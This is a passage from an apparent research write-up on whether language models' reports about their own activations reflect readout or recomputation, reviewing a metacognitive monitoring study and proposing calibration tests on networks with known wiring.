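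*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* tests reporting without an injection. The researchers ran models on sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, averaged the residual stream over each sentence and projected the average onto a chosen direction. They labelled sentences above the median 1 and the rest 0. They used 600 sentences to find the directions and another 600 for the test. In the test, they prompted the model with a series of labelled sentences and asked it to label a new one. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose with the number of examples. It was highest for a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and higher for high-variance directions than for low-variance ones. A linear classifier with full access to the activations did much better than the model.

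This reporting task can't distinguish readout from recomputation, because the text and the activations change together. As Lindsey points out, the model may use the meaning of the labelled sentences rather than its earlier activations. Changing the projection while keeping the text fixed would help separate the two explanations. Neither his study nor this one compares weights, so they show how to test for dependence but not whether comparing weights would have given the same answer.

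### Calibration on networks with known wiring

One could check that on networks where the right answer is known. No published study appears to have done this for prediction heads, so what follows is a proposal.

In one group of networks, the researcher would add a second neuron with the same input weights, bias and nonlinearity as the target, connect it to the prediction output, and block every path from the target to that output. In another group, the target would connect directly to the prediction output. The researcher should fix only the wiring and learn the weights by training, because setting all the weights by hand would determine the cosines in advance and make the test too easy.

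For linear heads on the residual stream, the researcher can fix the wiring by controlling what each head receives:

| What the head receives | How it can predict the neuron |
|---|---|
| The stream with the neuron's contribution subtracted | Recomputation or a correlated feature |
| The neuron's contribution added to the stream from an unrelated text | Readout only |
| Only what the layer's other neurons write | Correlated neurons only |
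| The normal stream | Any mixture, which the interventions can measure |

The researcher would train such heads for several hundred neurons, with different penalties and starting weights, and calculate the cosines between each head's weights and its neuron's input and output weights. Someone who doesn't know the wiring would then classify the heads from the cosines alone. The researcher should report the error rate separately for rarely active neurons and for neurons whose input and output weights point in similar directions.

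Deeper networks would need another method. Singh and colleagues mention Tracr, a tool that builds transformers from certain kinds of written programs, so the wiring is known from the start. These weights are probably tidier than trained ones, so a weight comparison might score better on them than in practice. Several training runs would also be necessary, because the directions a network uses to pass information seem to depend on its starting weights. When Singh and colleagues trained a second layer on top of a finished first layer, the second layer learned much faster if both had begun from the same random seed.
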